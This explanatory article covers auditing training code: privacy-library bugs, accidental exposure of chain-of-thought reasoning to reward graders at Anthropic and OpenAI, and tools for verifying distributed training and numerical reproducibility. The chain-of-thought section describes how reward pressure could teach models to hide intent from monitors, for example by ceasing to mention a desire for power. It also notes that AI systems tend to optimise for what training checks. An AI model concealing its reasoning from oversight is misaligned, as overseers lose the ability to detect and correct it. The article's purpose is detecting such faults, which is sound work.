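An audit that finds a violation still leaves the programmers to work out which part of the code is at fault. Cebere and colleagues built a tool that points to the faulty call and often needs only two runs. It relies on the fact that a private program should use private data only as input to its noise-adding functions. The test has three steps:

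1. Run the program on a small dataset. At each call to a noise-adding function, record the input, the settings, the output and the state of the random-number generator.
2. Run it again on a dataset that differs by one record. At each call, return the recorded output instead of drawing new noise, and restore the random-number generator to its recorded state.
3. Compare the two runs. The inputs to a noise-adding function may differ by at most the declared sensitivity, and everything the programmer has marked as independent of the data must be identical.

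Their demonstration program counts the records, doubles the count and adds noise for a sensitivity of 1. With three records the input to the noise function is 6, and with four it is 8. The inputs differ by 2, which is more than 1, so the test fails and names the call. (The same trick can reveal whether reward code depends on text that it should ignore.)

A small coding mistake breaks the privacy guarantee of a function in SmartNoise, a toolkit from Microsoft and the OpenDP project. The function estimates how the columns of a table vary together. It first clips extreme values to a permitted range and calculates the sensitivity for the clipped data. But the code then passes the wrong variable, so the function computes its result from the original data. A single extreme value can change that result by any amount, so no fixed level of noise is enough.

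The other bug was in JAM, an algorithm for producing artificial data that resembles a private dataset. JAM scores possible measurements by subtracting one error from another. Replacing one person's record can raise one error by 2 and lower the other by 2, so the score can change by 4. The original research code used 4, but the version in the Private-PGM library used a smaller number. The value apparently changed when somebody moved the code.

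They also found that Opacus, Meta's library for DP-SGD in PyTorch, calculates the expected batch size from the exact number of records. That number is itself private if the guarantee covers adding or removing a person. This fault matters mainly for small datasets. Someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier, and it was still there.

The paper's abstract gives a total of 13 violations in 12 libraries, but its table of results marks only 12 faults. One of those, in SmartNoise's accounting, overstates the privacy loss, which reduces accuracy unnecessarily but exposes nobody. Cebere and colleagues generally stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so they may have missed others. They found no violations in the parts they tested of several libraries, including JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy and OpenDP.

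### Why passing an audit proves little

An audit can disprove a privacy guarantee but cannot prove one, because it tries a single attack on a few of the pairs of datasets the guarantee covers. Tramèr and colleagues point out that if their altered digit had not exposed the bug, that would not have shown the code was private.

How much an audit can find depends heavily on what the auditor can see and do. Nasr and colleagues trained image classifiers with a proven ε of 8 and attacked them using only the finished models. The best attack gave a lower bound of about 1.6. The same code would have passed that audit if it had claimed an ε of 2, even though its true ε could have been as high as 8. Annamalai and colleagues saw a similar effect when they audited training with shuffling. When their attacker could insert only the target's own gradient, every measurement was below the reported ε, but stronger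 attackers showed that the same code violated its guarantee.

The number of models also limits how large an ε the audit can report. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a record and 1,000 without it, and the attack gets every one right. At 95% confidence, the false positive rate could still be 0.3%, so the standard formula can't give an ε above about 5.8, even if the code adds no noise at all.

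Record-and-replay testing doesn't need large samples, but it covers only the datasets and code paths that somebody tried. Its quick version also assumes that the noise-adding functions are correct, though they can leak information through rounding. The testing would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

Cebere and colleagues recommend avoiding hand-written privacy code where possible. Libraries such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics let programmers combine only approved operations, and they calculate the sensitivity instead of requiring programmers to declare it. However, a team may have to rewrite much of an existing training pipeline to use them.

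## Checking what the reward code can see

A privacy guarantee sets a numerical bound, and an attack on the finished model can show that the bound was exceeded. An exclusion guarantee, which states that a given signal never affects the reward, has no such bound to test. If the model's reasoning looks innocent, the model may have had nothing to hide, or training may have rewarded reasoning that looks innocent. The check therefore has to start with the reward code.

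Anthropic and OpenAI both try to keep a model's chain of thought out of its reward, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide signs of cheating or harmful intent. This rule is a claim about the training procedure, and it has a short formal statement. Let R(x, c, y) be the reward for task x when the model writes the reasoning c and then gives the answer y. The rule requires

R(x, c, y) = R(x, c′, y)

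for every task, every answer and every two reasoning texts c and c′. One pair of texts with different rewards is enough to refute it, however rarely such pairs come up in training.

### The errors at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to reward code in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. The error occurred in three areas of training: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science, engineering and mathematics tasks. It also affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

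Code that can read the reasoning doesn't necessarily use it. A script that runs a program's tests and counts the passes would return the same score whatever reasoning it received. But in some cases the reasoning went to preference models, networks trained to score a response roughly as a person would, and their scores can depend on any text they receive. Anthropic accepts that the exposure would have put some training pressure on the reasoning. The 8% is therefore the maximum share of episodes in which this error changed the reward, and the real share could be much lower.

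Anthropic says it does not know whether the error significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing it. The error was confined to three areas, but its effects may have spread to others because every episode adjusts the same weights. The company also reported other errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged that none of them posed a significant safety risk at this level of capability, but that together they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

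Even correct reward code would not have removed every influence on Mythos Preview's chain of thought. Early in training, the model learned by imitating transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones, and the oldest of these models had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic had also selected some of the transcripts using filters with access to the chain of thought. Hiding the chain of thought from a model's own reward code prevents neither influence, so the model can still learn to leave harmful content out of its reasoning.

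The April disclosure was the second for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with the model in February, had described a much smaller error, in which the reward took account of the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. In all of these episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse, and a disproportionate number came late in training. Although few episodes were affected, a safety researcher would particularly want the reasoning to be candid on these topics.

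Anthropic had already stated this rule in December 2025, when it added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 documentation to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought.

Later models had the problem too. According to a summary by the brokerage Webull, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) estimates that at least 2.7% of episodes were exposed for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and describes new controls meant to bring the figure below 0.1%.

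### Redwood Research's criticism

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took the April disclosure as evidence of a wider problem. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought) argues that the small error in Opus 4.6 should have led Anthropic to rework its development process, at least enough to prevent the same mistake from happening again. Redwood also counts an earlier case, Claude Opus 4, whose reasoning was exposed to grading, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid that and so had no clear rule for the code to follow.

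Redwood is more worried about future models than about these. Developers intend to use safety measurements to decide how to proceed, and perhaps when to pause. If training departs from the plan unnoticed, a measurement that was supposed to be independent of training may not be. Redwood expects such errors to become more likely as companies hand more development work to AI systems, which currently tend to do well at whatever training might check and could easily miss a fault like this.

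Redwood Research concedes in the same post that Anthropic's risk report relies little on the claim that its models' reasoning reveals their intentions, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority. Redwood therefore doesn't treat the errors as representative of Anthropic's safety work, and thinks the company tries harder on the parts its safety case depends on.

Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the post, also doubts that the accidents caused most of the damage. Greenblatt guesses that Claude models put noticeably less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, and that training is largely responsible, but mainly through a different mechanism. The models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and answer, and sometimes reason in the answer, which the reward is supposed to depend on. A training run like that could satisfy the equation above exactly, because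 the equation holds the answer fixed.

### OpenAI's scan of its past runs

In its post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward, and noted how willingly those models described their intent to misbehave. OpenAI later disclosed that it had made a similar mistake, which reading the models' output had not been enough to reveal.

In part of the reinforcement learning for several recent OpenAI models, graders could read the chain of thought. A grader here is a language model that reads a transcript and gives a score that feeds into the reward. OpenAI found the errors by running a program it had built to detect this kind of exposure over earlier training runs. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research's response to a draft of OpenAI's findings, lists GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant among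 the affected models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes, though the reviewer could not tell whether that meant 1.5% of all the model's reinforcement learning or of one portion.

OpenAI offered evidence that this did little harm. Letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave. OpenAI's score for monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

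Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer says the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is that modern training runs are so large that an influence too weak to measure in any one reward can act an enormous number of times.

The comparison of rewards was fairly coarse. Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with blind graders about as often as two blind graders with slightly different prompts agreed with each other. The reviewer thinks two such blind graders might plausibly disagree on 3% of episodes, in which case the comparison cannot rule out that seeing the reasoning changes the score in 1% of episodes. The reviewer also guesses that the reinforcement learning ran to ten trillion tokens. If so, 1% of 1.5% of the run is 1.5 billion tokens, which could be more training than almost any published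 experiment has used to study how quickly such pressure degrades a chain of thought.

The monitorability score could miss the damage as well. In the reviewer's example, the model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the exposed episodes, and the grader penalizes it only in those. That would be 1.5 episodes in every 100,000 (the review gives ten times as many, apparently by mistake). The model gradually learns not to mention the desire, while the rest of its reasoning and the score stay the same. The reviewer thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the training suppressed something like this. Even then, the reasoning would probably still show when the model was about to do something damaging, but it would no longer provide earlier evidence that the model had such a goal.

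OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this example unlikely but could not share their reasons. They did publish experiments in which various amounts of reinforcement learning did not change several properties of the reasoning, and all but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model. The reviewer finds the experiments convincing for the properties they measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but a rare admission might respond to training at a quite different speed.

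### How many episodes to read

Redwood estimates that someone who read the exact input to the reward code in 100 random episodes would probably have caught the larger Anthropic error. The arithmetic supports this. If a share p of episodes is exposed, one random check misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

For an 8% fault and 100 checks, that is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. For a 0.01% fault it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 99%.

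| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 checks all miss it | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 0.02% | 36 |
| 2.7% (Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at least) | 6.5% | 110 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 22% | 199 |
| 0.1% (the level Anthropic aims to get below) | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% (the most the smaller Opus 4.6 error affected) | 99% | about 30,000 |

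Finding no faults in 100 checks therefore means only that the exposed share is probably below about 3%. The calculation assumes that the reader would recognise the fault, and Redwood's estimate applies only if somebody has told the reader that the reasoning should not be there.

Redwood thinks that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a process to catch faulty tasks before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It says it is speculating about what happened inside the company, but guesses that many groups were writing training environments (types of task together with their reward code) in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all.

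If that is right, checking random episodes is inefficient. A fault in one environment's code may expose the reasoning in every episode that uses it, so checking each environment once would find the fault, even in environments that training rarely uses. This works less well if the exposure depends on something that varies within an environment, such as the kind of request. Redwood also suggests concentrating some checks on especially influential parts of training, such as the end, where the smaller error was most common. Another reason to check the environments one by one is that there may be no representative sample of episodes before the first run.

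### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood also proposes a test that a program can carry out on far more episodes than a person could read. It applies the definition of exclusion directly:

1. Take a saved episode, with its task, reasoning, answer and reward.
2. Replace the reasoning with a different text and leave everything else alone.
3. Run the reward code again and compare the two rewards.

If the reward code always gives the same result for the same input, any difference in reward proves that the reasoning affects it. The tester doesn't have to understand the code or know how the reasoning text got into it. The record-and-replay test for privacy libraries works in much the same way. Automation makes the 30,000 episodes in the last row of the table realistic.

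A team should include replacement text that a grader would be likely to react to, such as an admission of cheating, a statement of hostile intent or an instruction to score the answer zero. Suppose a grader gives a correct answer 8 out of 10, but only 5 if the reasoning admits that the answer was a guess. Swapping one bland piece of reasoning for another would leave the score at 8, and the test would pass even though the grader can see the reasoning.

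Graders that are themselves language models may give different scores to the same transcript, which makes weak effects hard to detect. Redwood's review of the OpenAI case gives the example of a grader that mostly ignores the reasoning but, 1% of the time, shifts its score by one point on a ten-point scale. If the shift is always downwards, the average change is 0.01 points. If the scores also vary at random with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average difference over n pairs of scores has a standard error of √(2/n), and it takes 80,000 pairs for the change to be twice the standard error. If the team can make the grader deterministic, for instance by fixing its random seed, the two scores in each pair must be identical whenever the code excludes the reasoning. A fault that changes 1% of scores then has a 95% chance of showing up within 299 episodes.

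A team can also test only whether the reward code receives the reasoning, which avoids the noise. The team puts a long random string into the reasoning and looks for it in everything the reward code receives. A match shows that the code has access to the reasoning, even if the grader ignored it. The search can miss reasoning that another program summarised or rewrote on the way, so both tests are worth running.

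To measure the strength of a fault that a test has found, Redwood Research recommends dividing the average difference between the rewards given with and without access to the reasoning by the standard deviation of the reward during training. The reviewer roughly estimates that the effect on the reasoning grows in proportion to this ratio. If the ratio is one ten-thousandth, a million exposed episodes would change the reasoning about as much as 100 episodes in which the reasoning alone decided the reward. The reviewer expects this proportionality for the simplest training methods with small steps and knows of no strong evidence against it, but suspects that the teams who run the largest training runs know much more about the question.

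## Checking that many machines carry out one algorithm

A theorem about training describes one set of weights that changes step by step. In a large run, those weights are spread over many chips because no single chip can hold them. BLOOM, an open language model that Hugging Face trained in 2022, has 176 billion weights, which take up 352 GB at two bytes each. According to *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), the run took three and a half months on 384 chips with 80 GB of memory each. At that rate, one such chip would have needed more than a century, even with enough memory.

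### When a split run equals the algorithm

Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* explains how BLOOM's developers split the work in three ways at once. In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process a different slice of the batch, then average their gradients so that every copy makes the same update. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few layers and passes its results to the chip with the next ones. Tensor parallelism divides individual layers, so each chip holds only part of a weight matrix. The number of chips needed is the product of the three splits, so a plan with 64 copies of a model, 16 groups of layers and 8 chips per layer needs 8,192 chips.

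Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, define what it means for the split version to be correct. Let f be the model as it would run on one machine, and g the split version. They are equivalent if

g(x) = f(x) for every input x

Every array of numbers in the one-machine computation must be recoverable from its pieces on the different chips. Depending on how the program divided the work, the array is any one of several identical copies, the sum of the pieces, or the pieces joined end to end. The condition covers a whole training step, including the gradients and the update. If it holds and both versions start from the same weights, their weights match after every step, apart from rounding. A theorem about the one-machine algorithm then applies to the split run too.

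A small matrix product shows how this can go wrong. Let x = (1, 2, 3, 4), and let W be the matrix with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3). One machine computes xW = (11, 17). Two chips can share the work if each takes half of x and the matching rows of W:

| Chip | Part of x | Rows of W | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 2) |
| B | (3, 4) | (2, 1) and (1, 3) | (10, 15) |
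| Sum of both | | | (11, 17) |

If the programmer forgets the final sum, chip A continues with (1, 2) and chip B with (10, 15). Both results are wrong, but each has the two entries that the next layer takes as input, so nothing crashes. Joining the two results end to end would give four numbers, which would probably cause an error in the next layer. Averaging the two results would give (5.5, 8.5), which again has the right shape. The programmer could also add up results from too many chips, so that the total includes numbers from another copy of the model, which is working on different examples.

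Lu and colleagues collected 79 bugs in the splitting code of three training frameworks, including Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed. One of them, in Megatron-LM, scaled the loss wrongly, and developers and users discussed it for months before they found the cause. Bugs in such frameworks often need only a small fix. Yu and colleagues examined 308 fixed bugs of all kinds, and 48% of the fixes changed ten lines of code or fewer.

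### Copies that drifted apart, and pieces that were the same

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) explains a bug of this kind in the DeepSpeed optimizer used for the BLOOM run. BLOOM's developers had divided its large layers among chips. The normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the model, hold less than 1% of the weights, so each chip in a group kept a full copy of them. The copies should have received identical updates, but the optimizer clipped the gradients for these layers only on the first chip. In plain gradient descent, if clipping cuts a gradient to a fifth of its length, the first chip's copy moves a fifth as far as the others.

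The copies drifted apart for 10 days. Loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers found the problem only because they were investigating another error. The repair took more than a week. If they hadn't noticed, the trouble would have come when they merged the chips' weights into one file, which has room for only one version of each layer. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model and merged the copies. The merged model's validation loss was 1.14% higher than it should have been after 2,000 steps, and 3.05% higher after 4,000.

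A convergence theorem is about one list of weights w, so it no longer describes the run once the machines' copies of w differ.

Hugging Face had the opposite problem in 2025 with SmolLM3, a small language model. Chips that should have drawn different random numbers shared a seed, and the team restarted the run after about a trillion tokens. When a program splits a layer across chips, each chip draws the starting weights for its own piece, so two chips with the same seed draw the same weights. A layer meant to have four different units, two on each chip, instead has two units and a duplicate of each. If nothing else distinguishes the chips, the duplicates compute the same outputs, receive the same gradients and remain duplicates, so the layer behaves like one with half as many units.

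If the randomly drawn pieces of a layer split across chips start out identical, the chips still carry out the algorithm correctly, but from a poor starting point. A convergence theorem that allows any starting point therefore still covers the run. A team can test for this fault by checking that the pieces differ across chips at the start. It can also compare copies of the same layer on different chips, which must always be identical.

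### Proving the plan before the run

TrainVerify, a tool by Lu and colleagues, tries to prove that g(x) = f(x) before training starts. It takes two descriptions of a training step, one for a single machine and one for the planned split, and replaces all the numbers with symbols. An automatic solver checks that the two sets of formulas agree for every possible input. In the matrix example, the solver would compare the formula for the first entry of xW with the formula for what each chip holds after the sum. If the sum were missing, the formulas would differ, and the solver would produce an input for which the results disagree.

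A model with hundreds of billions of weights is too large to check directly, so TrainVerify divides the step into short stages and shrinks the matrices. Every entry of a matrix product follows the same formula, so checking a tiny product is enough, as long as it still contains an addition. Lu and colleagues prove separately that equivalence for the small matrices implies equivalence for the full-size ones. With both techniques, one 32-core machine took 8 hours to verify the 8,192-chip plan described above for the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3. A plan for DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights on 2,048 chips, took 9 hours.

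The tool also exposed new faults in nnScaler, the framework it works with. In one, the program could split a text among chips without splitting the table of word positions to match. A chip that received the second half of a text would then treat it as the beginning.

The proof relies on much that it does not check. It assumes that the one-machine version is what the team wanted, so a flipped reward sign that appeared in both versions would go undetected. It also assumes that the low-level routines on the chips and the libraries that send data between them work correctly, and it treats numbers as exact. It represents the optimizer as a simple local update, so it might well have missed the BLOOM bug.

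Some plans deliberately differ from the one-machine model. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and training code for such models often chooses them from only some of the machines to reduce communication. TrainVerify lets a user replace this shortcut with the exact version before the check. The proof then holds for the exact version, while the real run still uses the shortcut as an accepted approximation.

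Other tools try to turn one version of the computation into the other through a chain of rewriting steps, each known to preserve the result. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) names three such tools, Aerify, Entangle and Scalify.

### Comparing one step with a trusted run

*TTrace* describes a tool that runs the real split program and a one-chip reference for one step, with the same starting weights and data, and compares their intermediate results layer by layer. To decide how large a difference is suspicious, the tool reruns the reference with input changes about the size of a rounding error and measures how much the results change. The two bugs examined most closely caused errors around a hundred times larger than rounding could explain.

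One of the known bugs made the first layer look up the wrong entries for some tokens. The loss curves of the faulty and correct programs differed by 3% only after more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. It can also locate a bug by feeding every layer correct inputs, which stops an error in one layer from spreading to the next. In one of the three new bugs it found, chips failed to synchronise the weights of a normalisation layer, much as in BLOOM.

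Lu and colleagues, who developed TrainVerify, object that rounding can hide real errors in a numerical comparison like TTrace's, and that a small test can miss bugs that appear only at full scale. TTrace does need a model small enough for its reference to fit on one chip. TTrace's developers object that a proof about the plan doesn't cover faults in the routines that carry it out, and TrainVerify does not check those routines. A team with the resources to use both tools should do so, because TrainVerify covers every input to the full plan and TTrace covers the software that will run.

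Neither TrainVerify nor TTrace would have caught SmolLM3's shared seed, because TrainVerify checks a training step but not the random draw before it, and TTrace supplies the starting weights itself.

### Watching the run for broken rules

TrainCheck, the tool from Jiang and colleagues, first records healthy programs, such as the examples that come with PyTorch, and infers rules that always held in them. It then checks a new run for violations during training. For BLOOM, the useful rule is that weights every chip holds in full must be equal on all chips. The tool also has to infer when a rule applies, since the pieces of a split layer should not be equal.

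TrainCheck can catch a fault that occurs only with certain data or at a certain scale. But it can miss an error that breaks none of its rules, and it isn't designed to detect poor choices of settings.

| Tool | When it runs | What a pass establishes | Measured results |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrainVerify | before training | the plan equals the one-machine model for every input, in exact arithmetic | caught all 14 reproduced bugs |
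| TTrace | before training | one step matched the reference on the data tested | caught 11 known bugs and found 3 new ones |
| TrainCheck | during training | the run has not broken a learned rule so far | caught 18 of 20 reproduced errors within one step and found 6 new bugs |

The table doesn't rank the tools, because each team chose its own bugs. Lu and colleagues, for instance, selected bugs in how work is split, which is what their tool checks.

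Tests of the model alone cover much less. *torchtest2* runs 18 checks on a PyTorch model before training, using a single batch and typically taking about a second. On 191 models from families that played no part in its development, *torchtest2* reports that it detected 78% of deliberately planted bugs. But the tool could not catch 15 of the 18 real bugs in TrainCheck's public collection. A test on one chip can find the planted bugs, which were in places such as the model, the loss and the optimizer's settings, but it can't detect copies of the weights drifting apart because it has only one copy.

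Amazon combines many kinds of check in a system called Plumbline. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, in 13 combinations of framework and model between September and October 2026. One check makes the chips exchange numbers whose correct sum or arrangement is known in advance, and requires every chip to get exactly that result. Another fills all the weights with an invalid value before loading a saved model, so that any weight the program fails to load stands out. A third saves a run, resumes it and compares every bit of its state.

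Wen and colleagues require that the reference not come from the code under test, and acknowledge that a bug in code shared by both would go undetected. This problem is common. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* reports 31 new silent bugs in PyTorch, 96% of which would have been missed by comparing CPU and GPU results. About three-quarters of the bugs had been in the library for more than three years.

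### Compilers that change the calculation

A compiler usually rewrites the source code to run faster on the chip. PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, should leave the results unchanged, but *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 116 confirmed bugs that made it produce wrong results with no crash or warning. Over one year, bugs of this kind made up 57 of the 296 problems that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority. One such bug kept the open language model OLMo from converging.

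The most common kind, about a fifth of the 116, involves operations that overwrite an array in memory. Suppose two variables refer to the same array, and the program changes it through one of them. If the compiler fails to track that they share the array, a later step may read the old values through the other variable. The source code is correct, so reading it won't reveal the fault.

Jiang and colleagues describe another case, in which the compiler reused an old version of a program when it should have produced a new one. If a developer ran the model once without computing gradients, the weights stopped updating.

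Li and colleagues built a benchmark of bugs, and five existing testing tools together detected only 33.8% of them. Their own tool, which uses a language model to alter existing tests so that they resemble known bug triggers, then found 23 new bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all 23 and marked 14 as high priority. Since new bugs are still turning up, it is worth running a few steps with the run's own model and settings, both with and without the compiler, and comparing the gradients.

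### Chips that miscalculate

Sometimes the program is correct but the chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Of the 88 silent training errors that Jiang and colleagues studied, 12% came from hardware or its drivers and 8% from compilers. Most of the 88 were taken from public bug reports, so these shares are weak evidence of how often faults occur in large runs.

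The damage varies from chip to chip. Faulty machines that a cloud provider had removed from service mostly made small errors in the gradients. Training on them could still end with different weights, and in some cases the loss suddenly jumped.

Comparing copies of the weights catches some of these faults, but not all. Suppose 64 chips each hold a copy of the model and average their gradients, and one chip returns a gradient value that is too large by 6.4. The average is too large by 0.1 on every chip. All 64 copies receive the same wrong update and remain identical, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. If the chip had made its error while applying the update, its copy would differ from the rest and the comparison would catch it.

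To find an error in the gradient itself, a team can repeat the calculation on other chips. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, presents a tool that compares two runs bit by bit and reports the first operation where they differ. At ByteDance, the tool has diagnosed more than twenty problems in production training, including silent data corruption that existing checks had missed, and cut debugging time from days to minutes. The method depends on healthy chips giving exactly the same result each time, so engineers first have to control harmless sources of variation.

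## Checking the arithmetic: rounding and results that do not repeat

Every run rounds its numbers, which is harmless in most training. But in reinforcement learning, rounding can break a condition of the theorem, and several research teams blame it for runs that collapsed.

### How rounding changes a sum

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. After every operation, the chip rounds the result to the nearest number that the format can hold. The 64-bit format, double precision, carries about 16 digits. Near 10¹⁶ its neighbouring numbers are 2 apart, so the chip rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 back to 10¹⁶. The order of the operations therefore matters:

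(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives a less extreme example. It adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. Their exact sum is zero, but the computed sums take 102 different values, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

Large models train in shorter formats, which save memory and time.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Next number above 1 | Largest number |
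|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.00000012 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 1.00098 | 6.6 × 10⁴ |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 1.0078 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E4M3 version) | 4 | 3 | 1.125 | 448 |

Suppose a program stores a weight of 1 in BF16 and the next update adds 0.003. The exact result, 1.003, is closer to 1 than to 1.0078, the next larger BF16 number, so it rounds back to 1. A thousand such updates should bring the weight to 4, but it stays at 1. If the step size is 0.001, the gradient at this point is −3. The weight is stuck there even though the step size can be well within the limit for which the classical theorem on gradient descent shows that the gradient goes to zero.

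The reinforcement learning experiments below often use a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and an Adam step usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate. A single update that small does not change any weight larger than about 0.0005 in BF16. Training programs normally avoid this by keeping a second copy of the weights in FP32 and applying the updates to that copy. A team can check that its program does so by counting how many stored weights change in one step.

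### Why results do not repeat

A chip that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors, so rounding makes results vary only if something changes the order. Thinking Machines Lab ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same answer every time, down to the last bit.

The usual explanation for varying results is that, in some GPU kernels, many cores add their results to one shared total in whatever order they finish. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a language model normally needs no such operation to generate text. The one common case is a widely used routine for the attention layers, which uses the operation in the backward pass, where gradients are computed. The usual explanation can therefore apply to training, though not to text generation. Another version of the routine avoids the problem but does 40% more arithmetic.

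When a model generates text, its answer to the same request can vary because the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The server processes several users' requests together in a batch. If the batch is large, each core can add up a whole row of numbers by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle this way, so the kernel splits each row among several cores and combines the partial sums, which changes the order of addition.

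Thinking Machines Lab prompted a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model set to always pick the most likely token. The answers should have been identical, but 80 different ones appeared, the most common 78 times. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, these kernels took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26, down from 55 in an earlier version.

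The result also depends on the number of chips, because splitting a layer among four chips groups the additions differently from splitting it among eight. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces kernels that add in one fixed order within and across chips, so the result is the same for any split. Without a fixed order like this, a run that resumes on a different number of chips won't repeat exactly, even with the same code, data and seed.

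### How far two runs drift apart

Two runs with the same seed can start to differ in the last digit of one weight. Each step of gradient descent enlarges such a difference along directions of negative curvature, which Cai and colleagues found in every language-model run they examined. If each step multiplies the difference by 1.01, it grows from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1 in about 1,400 steps. Growth in a real run would be less regular because the directions change during training.

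Two runs can diverge much faster in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data. If rounding changes one token in 10,000, a response of 8,000 tokens has a 55% chance of containing a changed token, and everything after that token may be different. A batch has hundreds of responses, so the two runs will probably train on different texts after the first step.

Training runs can produce different models that perform equally well. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained models independently on number puzzles with the same settings. They measured the KL divergence between these models and used this "noise floor" as their unit of distance. Another model, trained with a suitable correction on text from an 8-bit copy of itself, ended up 0.8 units from the normally trained models and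 had the same accuracy, 46.5%.

Repeating a training run with different seeds gives a rough idea of how much the scores vary. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained each of their models three times in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. For a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights and no correction, the average score on five mathematics tests was 68.26%, with a standard deviation of 0.27 points. For a smaller model with one of the corrections described below, the standard deviation was 2.47 points. A new seed changes much more than the rounding, so these figures probably overstate the effect of rounding alone.

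Most theorems about training apply to every run that meets their conditions, or to the average over many runs, and don't guarantee that two runs will agree. A run that doesn't repeat may still be covered by the theorem, as long as rounding hasn't violated one of the theorem's conditions.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

On-policy reinforcement learning assumes that the training texts come from the model being updated. In large runs, an inference engine built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates the texts, and a separate trainer computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they use different kernels and add numbers in different orders, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Researchers call this the training-inference mismatch.

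Let π be the trainer's probabilities and μ the sampler's. The correct gradient is the average of

R(y) · ∇log π(y)

over texts y drawn from π, where R is the reward. The program averages the same expression over texts drawn from μ.

Suppose a model has two possible outputs, A and B, which both earn a reward of 1. The trainer gives A a probability of 0.5, but the sampler gives it 0.52. The slope of log π with respect to the probability of A is 2 for output A and −2 for output B, so the correct average is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. The program instead gets 0.52 × 2 − 0.48 × 2 = 0.08, so it makes A more likely even though neither output is better.

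Programs usually subtract the average reward for the prompt, which would remove the error in this example. Li and colleagues explain that this isn't enough for longer texts, because the expected reward is above the prompt's average after a promising start and below it after a mistake, so the error comes back in the middle of the text.

Tiny differences in log probability add up over a long text. Suppose the two log probabilities differ by 0.001 at each of 10,000 tokens. If the signs of the differences are random, the total is typically about 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, and the two probabilities of the whole text differ by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.1. If the signs all agree, the total is 10 and the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

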